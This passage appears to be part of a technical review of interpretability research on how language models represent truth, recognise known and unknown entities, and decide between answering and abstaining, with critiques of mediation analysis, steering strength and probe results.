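Suppose D averages 0.6 for true statements and −0.6 for false ones, and the push raises the false average to 0.42. The score is then 1.02/1.2, or 0.85. For the reverse test, true and false swap places in the formula. Marks and Tegmark call the score the normalized indirect effect, or NIE, which is easy to confuse with the *natural* indirect effect, also abbreviated NIE.

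| Training statements | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and their negations | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
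| "Larger than" | Difference of means | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Difference of means | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

In the 13B model, the two directions trained on cities classify Spanish translations about equally well, but the difference-of-means direction has a normalized indirect effect roughly five times as large as the other's. This gap mostly disappears in the 70B model.

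The main result is reproducible. *MURANO* (Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues, 2026) presents software for running interpretability experiments and uses it to repeat the 13B test with cities and their negations. The repeat gave 0.88 and 0.98, compared with the original 0.85 and 0.97. It used the same method, so the agreement confirms the original values but doesn't settle how to interpret them.

### How large the push is

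For the difference of means, the push is that difference itself. As in other steering, every false statement gets the same push, regardless of what its reading would have been if it were true. In the Spanish dataset, half the words have the right translation and half a wrong one, so most statements have no counterpart that could supply that reading. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), a study of how models explain their own answers, instead reruns each item with a different cue and swaps in the reading from that run.

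The total addition is also larger than one average difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues added the vector at two tokens in every layer from 8 to 14, and these additions accumulate to seven times the average difference by layer 14. If the output depended linearly on the reading at layer 14 and the direction mediated 12% of the effect of truth, a projection swap would recover 12% of the effect, but the seven additions would recover 84%. Real networks are not linear, and the true fraction may be much higher than 12%, but a score of 0.85 cannot rule out a fraction that low.

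The size of the push also complicates the comparison between methods. Marks and Tegmark scaled each push so that, according to the probe, it turns the average false statement into the average true one. If the probe's direction makes an angle φ with the difference of means, this rule makes the push cos φ times as long as the difference of means. The push therefore moves the activation only cos²φ as far along the difference of means as a push in that exact direction would. If the output depended linearly on that movement alone, a cosine of 0.41 would reduce a score of 0.77 to 0.13. The low scores for logistic regression may therefore reflect a smaller push as well as a worse direction. A fairer test would give both pushes the same length.

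The size of the intervention may also explain a result that Marks and Tegmark found surprising. Adding "smaller than" statements to the "larger than" ones made the 13B probe more accurate on Spanish translations, but its normalized indirect effects fell from 0.71 and 0.79 to 0.26 and 0.53. In that model, the direction separating true from false statements is nearly opposite for the two kinds of statement, so averaging them should produce a short vector and a weak intervention. In the 70B model, both kinds separate along a common direction, and the effects hardly changed.

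Several of the 70B scores exceed 1, so the push lowered D for true statements past its average for false ones. The excess is small, but it could not have been large, because D cannot go below −1. If D averages 0.9 for true statements and −0.9 for false ones, the highest possible score is 1.9/1.8, or about 1.06. Scores of 1.01 to 1.03 could therefore come from a push that was much too strong.

### Truth, plausibility and the expected answer

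The direction trained on likely and unlikely text poses the biggest problem for a claim about truth. It scored 0.70 and 0.54 in the 13B model, better than every logistic regression direction there. Marks and Tegmark suggest that it works because truth and probability are closely correlated among the Spanish translations. If so, the test cannot show whether a push changes how the model represents a statement's truth or only its plausibility. Their best direction scored 0.15 and 0.43 higher, so it probably captures more than plausibility, though the gap may also reflect a difference in the size of the pushes. Repeating the test on negated translations, where the correlation reverses, would separate the effect of truth from that of plausibility.

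A direction can also track the answer the task calls for. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, trained models to report a secret bit truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With an ally, the true bit and the expected answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations could learn either one. For one such model, that probe's AUC for the true bit in conversations with a rival was 0.006, almost perfectly backward. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation reached 1.000. Marks and Tegmark partly avoid this problem by extracting directions from statements presented without a question. But their push could still work by favoring the word "TRUE". They could check by telling the model to write "FALSE" after true statements and "TRUE" after false ones. If the direction represents truth, the same push should then favor "FALSE".

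The effect looks much smaller when the outcome is the model's internal assessment of a different statement. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) used the same intervention to move premises along truth directions, then used those directions to read the probability of a hypothesis that followed from or contradicted the premise. The probabilities changed in the expected direction, but by at most about ten percentage points. If the intervention fully reversed a premise's truth for the model, the probabilities of hypotheses that depend on it would probably change more.

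### One truth direction or several

Probes trained on statements without "not" often fail on statements that contain it. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal* (2024), explain this failure with two directions. Let τ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Their account amounts to

h = μ + τt_G + τp t_P,

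where μ collects everything unrelated to truth. The direction t_G separates true from false whatever the wording, while t_P reverses when the statement contains a negation. Affirmative statements therefore separate along t_G + t_P and negated ones along t_G − t_P. A study restricted to affirmative statements could capture both parts with one direction, but a study that mixes the two kinds would need a plane.

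Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that the plane reflects a stage in the computation. In Llama-3.1-8B, t_P accounts for about 0.38 of the truth-related variance at layer 7 and t_G for about 0.1. At layer 12, the layer that Bürger and colleagues analyzed, each accounts for about 0.33, and t_G dominates in later layers. If the two directions are perpendicular and these shares are proportional to their squared lengths, the cosine between the affirmative and negated axes is

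(0.10 − 0.38) / (0.10 + 0.38) = −0.58

at layer 7 and 0 at layer 12. It then rises toward 1. Marks and Tegmark saw the same sequence in LLaMA-2-13B, where the axes for cities and their negations were first opposite, then perpendicular and finally aligned. The number of directions that a study needs thus depends on the layer.

The truth direction also depends on the prompt and task. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on bare statements and on the same statements after a request to judge them. For simple facts, the two probes were almost perpendicular in many layers. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) reports that context changes the direction separating true from false statements and generally increases the separation. An average difference measured on bare statements may therefore have the wrong size and direction for a prompt with labeled examples. Probes can also transfer poorly to harder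 tasks. A probe trained to judge how many of two cities are in a country had an AUC of only 0.57 when the list grew to five, although a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that not every model has a consistent truth direction and that more capable models have stronger ones.

Even a direction that works across many domains may not be a basic unit of the model's computation. In a discussion of *Truth is Universal* on the Alignment Forum, Bürger agreed that t_G could be a combination of other features. Ying and colleagues extracted five perpendicular directions that each classified statements well in every domain they tested. After removing such general directions, they found others that worked in one domain but performed close to chance elsewhere. Cho and colleagues estimated that the signal separating correct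 from incorrect statements has three to eight dimensions.

These counts are based on prediction, whereas Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, counted directions that control a model's answers. They asked models to answer "Yes" or "No" to factual statements and trained sets of up to five perpendicular vectors, each meant to turn "No" into "Yes" when added and "Yes" into "No" when ablated. They then sampled directions from the cone formed by combining these vectors with nonnegative weights. In Qwen2.5-7B, the sampled directions flipped 100% of answers regardless of the number of vectors. In Gemma-2-2B, the rate fell from 100% with two vectors to 27% with five.

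This is good evidence that many directions *can* flip an answer, but weak evidence that the models normally use them. Training selected each vector for its effect, and Liu and Chen found this procedure the most likely to exploit hidden pathways. All but the first vector in each cone are also almost exactly perpendicular to the difference of means, with cosines of around 10⁻⁹. Random directions in Gemma-2-9B's 3,584-dimensional space would typically have cosines of about 0.017, so this probably comes from the training procedure. True and false statements have the same average reading along any direction perpendicular to the difference of means. Ablating such a direction can still flip answers by removing something that both kinds of statement share, but a projection swap would leave the average reading unchanged. A five-dimensional cone can therefore control answers even if only one direction,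 or none of the five, mediates them.

### Judging a statement and inventing an answer

A mediated fraction for truth, even if properly measured, would be a different quantity from one for hallucination. In Marks and Tegmark's experiments, the exposure is whether the experimenter's sentence is true, and the outcome is the label the model gives it. At the end of the question about Wilson Brown, the commit-abstain margin already favors either answering or abstaining, but the model has not yet written a date, so a truth direction has no claim to classify.

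The truth experiments also deliberately used facts the models had learned. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) added statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", and labeled them neither true nor false. Across 16 models, they found that the signal for "neither" was distinct from the signals for true and false, and that those two signals were not exact opposites. An ordinary truth probe has no "neither" category and often confidently classifies such statements as true or false. Much of the difference between the model's representations of LeBron James and Wilson Brown could therefore lie off the truth axis, where a swap along that axis would not change it.

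In one test, a truth direction helped only a little even when the model had already written something to check. Lu and colleagues applied the truth-and-polarity method of Bürger and colleagues to the written reasoning of three models, where the task was to find steps that introduced an error. Its AUC was between 0.58 and 0.68. Other probes trained on the same labels reached 0.81 to 0.93, so the activations contained a usable signal, but the method missed most of it.

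Ying and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B along truth directions and measured the ratio of the probability of the right answer to that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Directions specific to one domain raised the log of this ratio by an average of 0.05, which improves the odds by about 5%. The general direction lowered it by 0.07. The domain-specific gain was about 0.10 on questions where the right answer was already much more likely, and close to zero where the wrong answer was more likely.

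## Entity recognition and unanswerable questions

The studies closest to the Wilson Brown question vary whether the model can answer and measure whether it answers. In several, changing a direction changed how often the model abstained. None swapped readings between matched questions and divided the result by the total effect, so they constrain the mediated fraction but don't determine it.

### Latents for known and unknown names

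Ferrando and colleagues took about 35,000 players, movies, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and sorted them by whether Gemma 2 could give facts about them. They found "known" and "unknown" latents with sparse autoencoders trained on the base model, before chat training, and then used these latents to steer the chat version. As a check, they tested the latents on 283 songs released after the model's training data ended. The "unknown" latents activated more often on these songs, and the "known" latents less often.

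The main experiment used samples of 100 questions about unknown entities. Ferrando and colleagues changed the activations at the end of the entity's name and at the tokens that close the user's message. As a control for each steering intervention, they added ten random latents at the same layer and strength. The table matches their interventions with the four runs of mediation analysis.

| Intervention | Name in the question | Effect on abstention | Nearest of the four runs |
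|---|---|---|---|
| Add the unknown-entity direction | Unknown | Rises to almost 100% in Gemma 2 2B | None, because the reading goes past its unknown-name value |
| Add the known-entity direction | Unknown | Falls slightly in Gemma 2 2B; does not fall in Llama 3.1 8B | Unknown name, known-name reading |
| Remove the unknown-entity direction | Unknown | Falls a lot in Gemma 2 2B | Unknown name, but with the reading fixed at zero |
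| Add the unknown-entity direction | Known | Rises in Llama 3.1 8B | Known name, unknown-name reading |

The removal result comes closest to a mediated effect. Ferrando and colleagues replaced every matrix W that writes to the residual stream with W − Wddᵀ, where d is the unknown-entity direction, so no component could write along d. The unknown-entity latent is normally off for known names, so removing it moves an unknown name toward the known-name state. But the removal also sets the reading to zero at every layer and token, and the reading on a known name can be nonzero even when the latent is off. The drop in abstention may therefore include some reference interaction. The Gemma results also cover only unknown names, so they don't give a total effect to divide by. A more precise test would subtract only the latent's contribution on unknown-name questions and also measure abstention on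 known names.

The strength of the pushes is another obstacle. One example varied the strength of a push, apparently along the unknown-entity direction, when Gemma 2 2B was asked where the player Leo Barnhorst was born. The model invented a birthplace at strengths of 0 and 100, abstained from 200 to 400, described him as a soccer player at 500, and changed his name to Leo Barnhart at 800. The main experiment used strengths of 400 to 550, about twice the length of the activation, so even a push of 200 was nearly as long as the activation itself.

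The experiments on attention used a gentler push, with a strength of 100 in the Gemma models and 20 in Llama. Certain later heads in Gemma 2 2B fetch facts from the name. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, one of them promotes "Clippers" and "Raptors", two of his teams. These heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Steering toward "unknown" lowered the attention to known names, and steering toward "known" raised the attention to unknown ones. Ferrando and colleagues compared each latent's average effect across later heads with that of ten random latents, and counted how many it significantly beat:

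| Model | "Known" latent raises attention | "Unknown" latent lowers attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

In Gemma 2 9B, the second-best "unknown" latent beat nine of the ten. Because the pushes were smaller, these results are better evidence of what the directions normally do than the abstention rates are. They also suggest that, for these directions, swapping at the name would give a different fraction from swapping at the end of the prompt.

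Ferrando and colleagues made one mixed run, but for a different mediator and outcome. They copied whole activations from a known-name prompt into an unknown-name prompt and measured whether the model favored the known player's team. Their printed formula divides the patched logit difference by the known-name one, without subtracting the unknown-name baseline from either. If the known-name difference is 6, the unknown-name difference is −2 and the patched difference is 2, the formula gives 2/6, or 33%, even though the patch closed 4/8, or 50%, of the gap.

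### A default of declining to answer

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A group of "can't answer" features is on by default and leads the model to reply that it lacks information. When a question names a well-known person, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, "known entity" features suppress this default and the model answers. When the name is invented, such as Michael Batkin, the default stays active and the model declines to answer.

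Activating the "known answer" features on the Batkin question quite consistently made the model say that he plays chess. This resembles the run that paired an unknown name with a known-name reading. The reverse run was less successful, as activating the "unknown name" features on the Jordan question was apparently not enough to make the model decline. Suppressing the "known answer" features, however, sometimes made it reply with words such as "Hypothetical".

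The interventions were strong compared with the features' normal activity, so the successes do not show how much the features affect the model's answers at their natural levels. The failure on the Jordan question is more informative, because if pushing the features strongly toward "unknown name" did not make the model decline, their natural activity probably would not either. Their pure indirect effect on that question is probably close to zero. Suppressing them on the Batkin question made the model invent an answer, so their total indirect effect may be large. Together these results suggest a positive interaction, but they come from very few questions, and the mediator is a group of features rather than one direction.

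According to Anthropic, some hallucinations occur when the "known entity" features activate for a name that the model recognizes but knows nothing else about. For example, when asked to name a paper written by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave a famous one that he did not write. Some of the "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan, and strongly suppressing them made the model decline to answer. Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

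### A direction for confabulation

Ardoin, Cai and Wunder (2025), in *Where Confabulation Lives*, looked for one direction that works across many kinds of question. They wrote questions about real and invented entities in eight categories, including proteins, airports, celebrities and legal topics. They took activations from layer 14 of Llama 3 8B, just before the reply, and compressed them with a version of PCA that gives most coordinates a weight of zero. Their vector is the difference between the average compressed activations for real and invented entities.

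A classifier trained on celebrities was 91.5% to 99% accurate on the other seven categories, but one trained on medical questions was at chance, 50%, on five of the other seven. A classifier trained on all the other categories was 92.5% accurate on medical questions, so the information was there, and the unsupervised compression had picked out something else. Ardoin and colleagues also trained a classifier on questions that need no knowledge of the entity, such as asking for the last letter of "Marie Curie", and it performed near chance on the original questions. They conclude that their method detects how the model responds to factual questions, not merely whether it knows the entity. The medical result weakens this control, because the compression could have missed the relevant feature here too.

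They then steered with the celebrity vector at strengths from −8 to 8. The vector is a difference between class averages, so a strength of 1 shifts the model's activations by roughly the normal gap between the classes, and most of the range goes beyond that. Stronger negative steering made the model confabulate less about invented entities, while its answers about real ones stayed largely intact until the steering became extreme. Another language model judged the replies and agreed with human labels 95% of the time.

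These runs include both kinds of name, and the results at a strength of about 1 could support a rough fraction, but Ardoin and colleagues studied the overall trend and did not calculate one. Its sign is also uncertain. They label the model's refusal to discuss an invented disease "retrieval-steered", which suggests a push toward the average for *real* entities. In Gemma 2 2B, a push toward "known" had the opposite effect. If the label is literal, giving an unknown name its known-name reading would raise abstention, and the total indirect fraction for abstention would be negative. One possible reason is that the average for invented entities comes partly from questions on which the model was about to make something up. Ardoin and colleagues suggest that their direction may combine an "unknown topic" feature with a "creative" one.

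### Questions with no answer

A model can recognize every entity in a question and still be unable to answer it, for example when the question is about the future. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which linear probes detected unanswerable questions and interventions along the probes' directions changed whether models abstained.

In a 2026 experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes detected whether a question was answerable much better than they predicted whether the model would correctly abstain. The experiment used 3,369 questions, about 31% of them unanswerable, and read the activations at the last token of the prompt. A linear probe at layer 15 separated answerable from unanswerable questions with 97.4% balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracies on the two classes. The best probe for correct abstention reached 74.1%. The table shows the average reading along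 the layer 15 difference of means, where a higher reading means "answerable".

| | Model abstained | Model answered |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable question | 641 questions, reading 1.56 | 1,696 questions, reading 1.43 |
| Unanswerable question | 252 questions, reading −1.47 | 780 questions, reading −1.82 |

By these counts, the model abstained on 24.4% of unanswerable questions and 27.4% of answerable ones. The total effect is about −3 percentage points, less than two standard errors from zero, so there is almost no effect for the direction to mediate. The two sets of questions are not matched, which may explain the result. The answerable questions came from trivia collections, and the model may not have known many of the answers, in which case it was right to abstain.

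The unanswerable questions that the model answered also looked slightly *more* unanswerable in the readings, on average, than those on which it abstained. This contradicts the simple explanation that the model answers because it fails to register that a question is unanswerable. The type of question could produce this pattern, for example if the model tends to give playful answers to sillier questions. The experiment contains only ordinary runs, so it cannot show what would happen if the reading changed. A small language model also produced the abstention labels, and only 15 of them were checked by hand.

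In the 2026 workshop paper *Two Refusals or One?*, Aaliyan did intervene in the same model, computing an abstention direction as the difference of means between contrasting prompts. A separate linear probe reached 1.00 accuracy on held-out prompts, but ablating the direction had only a weak effect. Aaliyan also found that abstention and safety refusals do not share a dominant direction.

The weak effect suggests that the proportion eliminated is small for Aaliyan's direction and choice of layers. The pure indirect effect could still be large if another signal can produce abstention by itself, as in the OR arrangement. The choice of direction also matters, since abstention fell when Ferrando and colleagues removed their unknown-entity direction from the weights of Llama 3.1 8B.

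The size of the total effect depends heavily on the questions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct abstained on 24% of the unanswerable questions in the experiment above and, before ablation, on 82% of the relevant prompts in Aaliyan's study. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, its margin favored abstention on 65% to 98% of unanswerable questions, depending on the dataset. The fraction of the effect that runs through one direction could therefore differ greatly between these question sets, even for the same direction and model.

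### The commit-abstain circuit

Nguyen and colleagues tested ten chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on three kinds of unanswerable question: those with no definitive answer, those whose accompanying passage lacks the answer, and multi-step questions with a supporting document removed. The sign of the commit-abstain margin matched the reply 97.6% of the time on average, and at least 95.8% of the time for every combination of model and dataset. Most of the mismatches were replies that began like an answer but did not go on to give one.

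Their results give a rough total effect. Averaged over models and datasets, the margin favored abstaining on 72.8% of unanswerable questions and 29.4% of answerable ones, a difference of 43 percentage points. The difference ranged from 30 points in Llama-3.2-3B to 58 in Gemma-3-12B. Nguyen and colleagues never moved activations between an answerable question and its unanswerable counterpart, so the study has no indirect effect to divide by this total.

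They instead looked for the components behind the margin. The margin is a sum of contributions from every attention head and MLP, plus a constant, if the final rescaling stays fixed. They gave each of 72 to 87 promising components per model a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies its output. Training adjusted all the gates together to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. It then continued twice from the same point:

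1. One run added pressure to open every gate. Components whose gates stayed closed received the label "abstention-promoting".
2. The other added pressure to close every gate. Components whose gates stayed open received the label "commitment-promoting".

Nguyen and colleagues repeated this with ten random starting points and kept a component only if it got the same label at least eight times. The circuit contained 2.0% to 11.8% of each model's heads and MLPs (median 5.2%). About a quarter of its components were MLPs. The circuit's direct contributions alone gave the margin the right sign in 88% of cases.

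The labels are easy to misread because they depend on the difference between a component's contributions to the margin on answerable and unanswerable questions. Suppose a head adds 1 to the margin on answerable questions and subtracts 2 on unanswerable ones. Training keeps its gate open, so it counts as commitment-promoting, even though it directly accounts for 3 units of the margin's fall when a question becomes unanswerable and so helps the model abstain where it should. Nguyen and colleagues give the opposite case, a component that counts as abstention-promoting but pushes toward answering on both kinds of question, adding 0.3 on answerable ones and 1.5 on unanswerable ones.

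#### How joint gating differs from mediation

Gating scales a component's output toward zero and tests whether the margin then separates the two sets of questions less well. Unlike mediation analysis, it does not use a matched run. It produces a list of components without estimating their share of the effect.

Training the gates together can reveal components that matter only in combination, which swapping them one at a time would miss. It can also overlook redundant components. If two heads do the same job, the pressure to close gates may close either head's gate and leave the other open. Training from different starting points might then keep different heads, so neither would get the same label eight times out of ten.

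The two methods could be combined. After gating has identified a circuit, an experimenter could record the whole circuit's outputs while the model processes a question with its supporting document, then insert them while it processes the same question without the document. The circuit's total indirect fraction would be the resulting change in the margin divided by the difference in margin between the two versions. A projection swap could then show how much of that fraction one direction carries.

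#### Removing and amplifying the components

Removing the abstention-promoting components switched 17.1% of all test questions from abstaining to answering and 7.8% from answering to abstaining. Removing the commitment-promoting components also increased answering, with 31.7% of questions switching to an answer and 3.4% to abstention. The margin's AUC for telling answerable from unanswerable questions fell by 0.17, compared with 0.069 when Nguyen and colleagues removed random components. They call the extra answering counterintuitive, but it makes sense if many of these components, like the head in the first example, lower the margin on unanswerable questions.

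Nguyen and colleagues also multiplied the components' outputs. These are the average error rates across the ten models:

| Multiplier | Wrong abstentions, with commitment-promoting components amplified | Wrong answers, with abstention-promoting components amplified |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 32.0% | 29.6% |
| 3 | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| 10 | 5.9% | 26.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.8% | 26.3% |

They conclude that the commitment-promoting components can drive the decision on their own, while the abstention-promoting ones can only correct it. In their account, commitment builds up in earlier layers, and the correction often comes too late or is too weak to reverse it.

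However, the asymmetry appears only at extreme strengths. Tripling the outputs reduces the two kinds of error by almost the same amount, 11.0 and 9.9 percentage points. At a multiplier of 1,000, the amplified components overwhelm the rest of the residual stream, and this damage alone could shift the measurement toward answering, because only 17 tokens count as the start of an abstention and every other token counts as the start of an answer. If the margin uses the top tokens after the intervention, a model that produces nonsense will nearly always appear to answer.

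Damage would remove wrong abstentions and leave wrong answers in place, as happened in eight of the ten models. The Gemma models were exceptions. In Gemma-3-12B, the most extreme amplification cut wrong abstentions from 18.1% to 5.9% and wrong answers from 27.9% to 10.8%, so the asymmetry between the two reductions almost disappeared. The results at a multiplier of 3 are better evidence that the abstention-promoting components matter, because such damage would not make a model abstain more.

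Nguyen and colleagues trained a small network to decide when to abstain, using the circuit's separate contributions as input. It was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the sign of the margin and cut wrong abstentions from 32.0% to 12.7%. Logistic regression, which only reweights the contributions, achieved 10.6 of those 12.2 points. The contributions therefore contain useful information about answerability that the models use poorly when they add them up.

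### One gate or many signals

A model could confabulate because a single dominant gate that controls whether it answers misfires. Alternatively, several signals could add up, with the model abstaining only when their sum crosses a threshold. Suppose an unknown name lowers the margin in favor of answering from 5 to −3, a total effect of 8. The gate might contribute 7.2 of that effect under the first explanation, while five equal signals might contribute 1.6 each under the second.

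| | One gate | Five equal signals |
|---|---|---|
| Fraction mediated by one direction, on the margin | 90% | 20% |
| Margin for a known name given the unknown-name reading | −2.2, so the model abstains | 3.4, so it still answers |
| A typical confabulation | The gate has its known-name reading, and the margin is 4.2 | Two signals are missing, and the margin is 0.2 |
| Margin after restoring the missing reading, or one of the two | −3, so the model abstains | −1.4, so it abstains |

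Restoring a reading fixes the confabulation under both accounts, so success does not distinguish between them. Inserting an unknown-name reading into a known-name question is a better test. Existing results lean toward many signals, since activating "unknown name" features did not stop Claude from answering about Michael Jordan, and Llama 3 8B still gave known answers under moderate steering. However, neither experiment used natural readings, and a gate could lie along a direction nobody has tested.

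If confabulation happens because a single gate misfires, the readings for unknown names that lead to confabulation should resemble those for known names. The Karpathy example partly fits this prediction, because the "known answer" features were weakly active. The unanswerable questions in the Llama experiment do not fit it, because the model answered questions that its activations clearly marked as unanswerable. There may be a gate for unfamiliar names that does not cover questions about the future or missing documents.

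How often a model invents an answer also depends on the type of fact requested. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked four models 3,000 questions about invented subjects, covering 15 relations such as a company's CEO or a landmark's country. For each relation, they measured how well a single linear formula could turn the model's representation of a subject into its representation of the answer. The better the formula worked, the more often the models invented an answer instead of abstaining, with correlations from 0.58 to 0.84. Lu and colleagues suggest that a plausible answer is easy to produce for such relations, such as "United States" for the invented landmark Tedoso Hall. The evidence is correlational, and some relations may have fewer common answers to guess from. But all the subjects were invented, so a gate that responded only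 to whether the name is known would not produce this variation.

The one-gate and many-signals accounts predict different mediated fractions. If there is one gate, the pure and total indirect fractions on the margin should both be high across relations and should barely rise as the experimenter swaps more directions. If there are many signals, one direction should mediate a modest share, which varies with the type of question, and swapping more directions should increase the mediated share. Abstention rates are less useful for this comparison because of the threshold, and redundant signals would complicate it by making the pure fraction larger than the total one.

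Putting the name before the relation would make the test sharper, as in "Consider the company Dalete Systems. Who is its CEO?" and "Consider the company Dalete Systems. What country is it in?" A transformer processes each token using only the tokens before it, so the reading at the end of the name is identical in both questions. That reading alone therefore can't explain any difference in abstention between them.
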